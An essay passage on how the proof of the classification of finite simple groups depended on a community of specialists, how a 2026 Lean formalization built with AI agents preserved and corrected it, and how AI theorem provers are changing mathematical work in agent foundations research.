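The classification of finite simple groups is a more extreme case of knowledge that depended on a community. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the basic parts from which every finite group is built. About 100 mathematicians contributed to the proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

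In *A Group Theory of Group Theory* (2012), the historian Alma Steingart found that this community's methods had spread largely through personal contact, and that the printed proofs served as a kind of shorthand for people who already knew the methods. As the community dwindled, the theorem risked becoming "uninvented". The articles would still exist, but nobody would know how to fit them together. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, also use the classification to examine the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics.

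Scientific American reported in 2015 that four of the experts had responded by publishing a 350-page overview, and Thomas (2015), in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, described a group partway through rewriting the entire proof. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code.

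The Lean formalization preserves the exact definitions and the dependencies between results, so anyone can now inspect them without relying on the memory of a few specialists. The work also exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, besides many misprints and missing conditions. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that one published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem had a flaw, and that they used a different route. A reader who trusted the experts might never have noticed the flaw.

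Lean can check a proof without any record of the strategy behind it. In 1954 Richard Brauer proposed identifying simple groups through their involutions, symmetries that cancel themselves out when repeated, and through the other symmetries that commute with them. Nine years later Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group has an involution, apart from the simplest family. Lean can't check the steps that depend on the Feit–Thompson theorem without that theorem, but the code would be just as valid if nobody remembered why Brauer thought involutions were a promising place to look. Axiom explains his idea in ordinary English in a blog post. People also gave the agents a plan of the proof before they started, so the check drew on human understanding of how the parts fit together.

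A Lean version of *Logical Induction* would have similar benefits and limits. It would guarantee that the market exists and make every assumption explicit, which would help a newcomer state the problem correctly. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have already done this for cooperation between programs like FairBot. But a computer could check every step of the *Logical Induction* proof without anyone mentioning AIXI or explaining why an agent needs beliefs about the results of its own actions. Somebody would have to explain that motivation separately, in the equivalent of Axiom's blog post.

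### When AI can prove the conjectures

AI systems can now prove many conjectures once somebody has stated them, so a newcomer needs less technical skill to turn a clear question into a theorem. Choosing the question matters more, as AFFINE's organisers argued. The team behind First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, made a similar point, highlighted by Anthropic (2026), that most modern research is about working out what the question is. In a 2026 thread, *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a researcher reported that language models were good at finding known results and sometimes combined a few into a proof, but were almost always useless for new theory. The researcher was describing older models and was still testing Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, but already found them better at what their predecessors did fairly well. In a neighbouring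 area of alignment theory, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, described how a researcher at the start-up Resolution wrote a 112-page plan with AI agents, and the agents then produced about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week. Understanding the results still takes time. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimated a productivity gain of only about 50%, although AI could often do hours of work in minutes. Newcomers are also combining AI with mentors. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a study of how people can end up in bad equilibria with their own future selves, relied substantially on AI for its mathematics, and Richard Ngo mentored its author.
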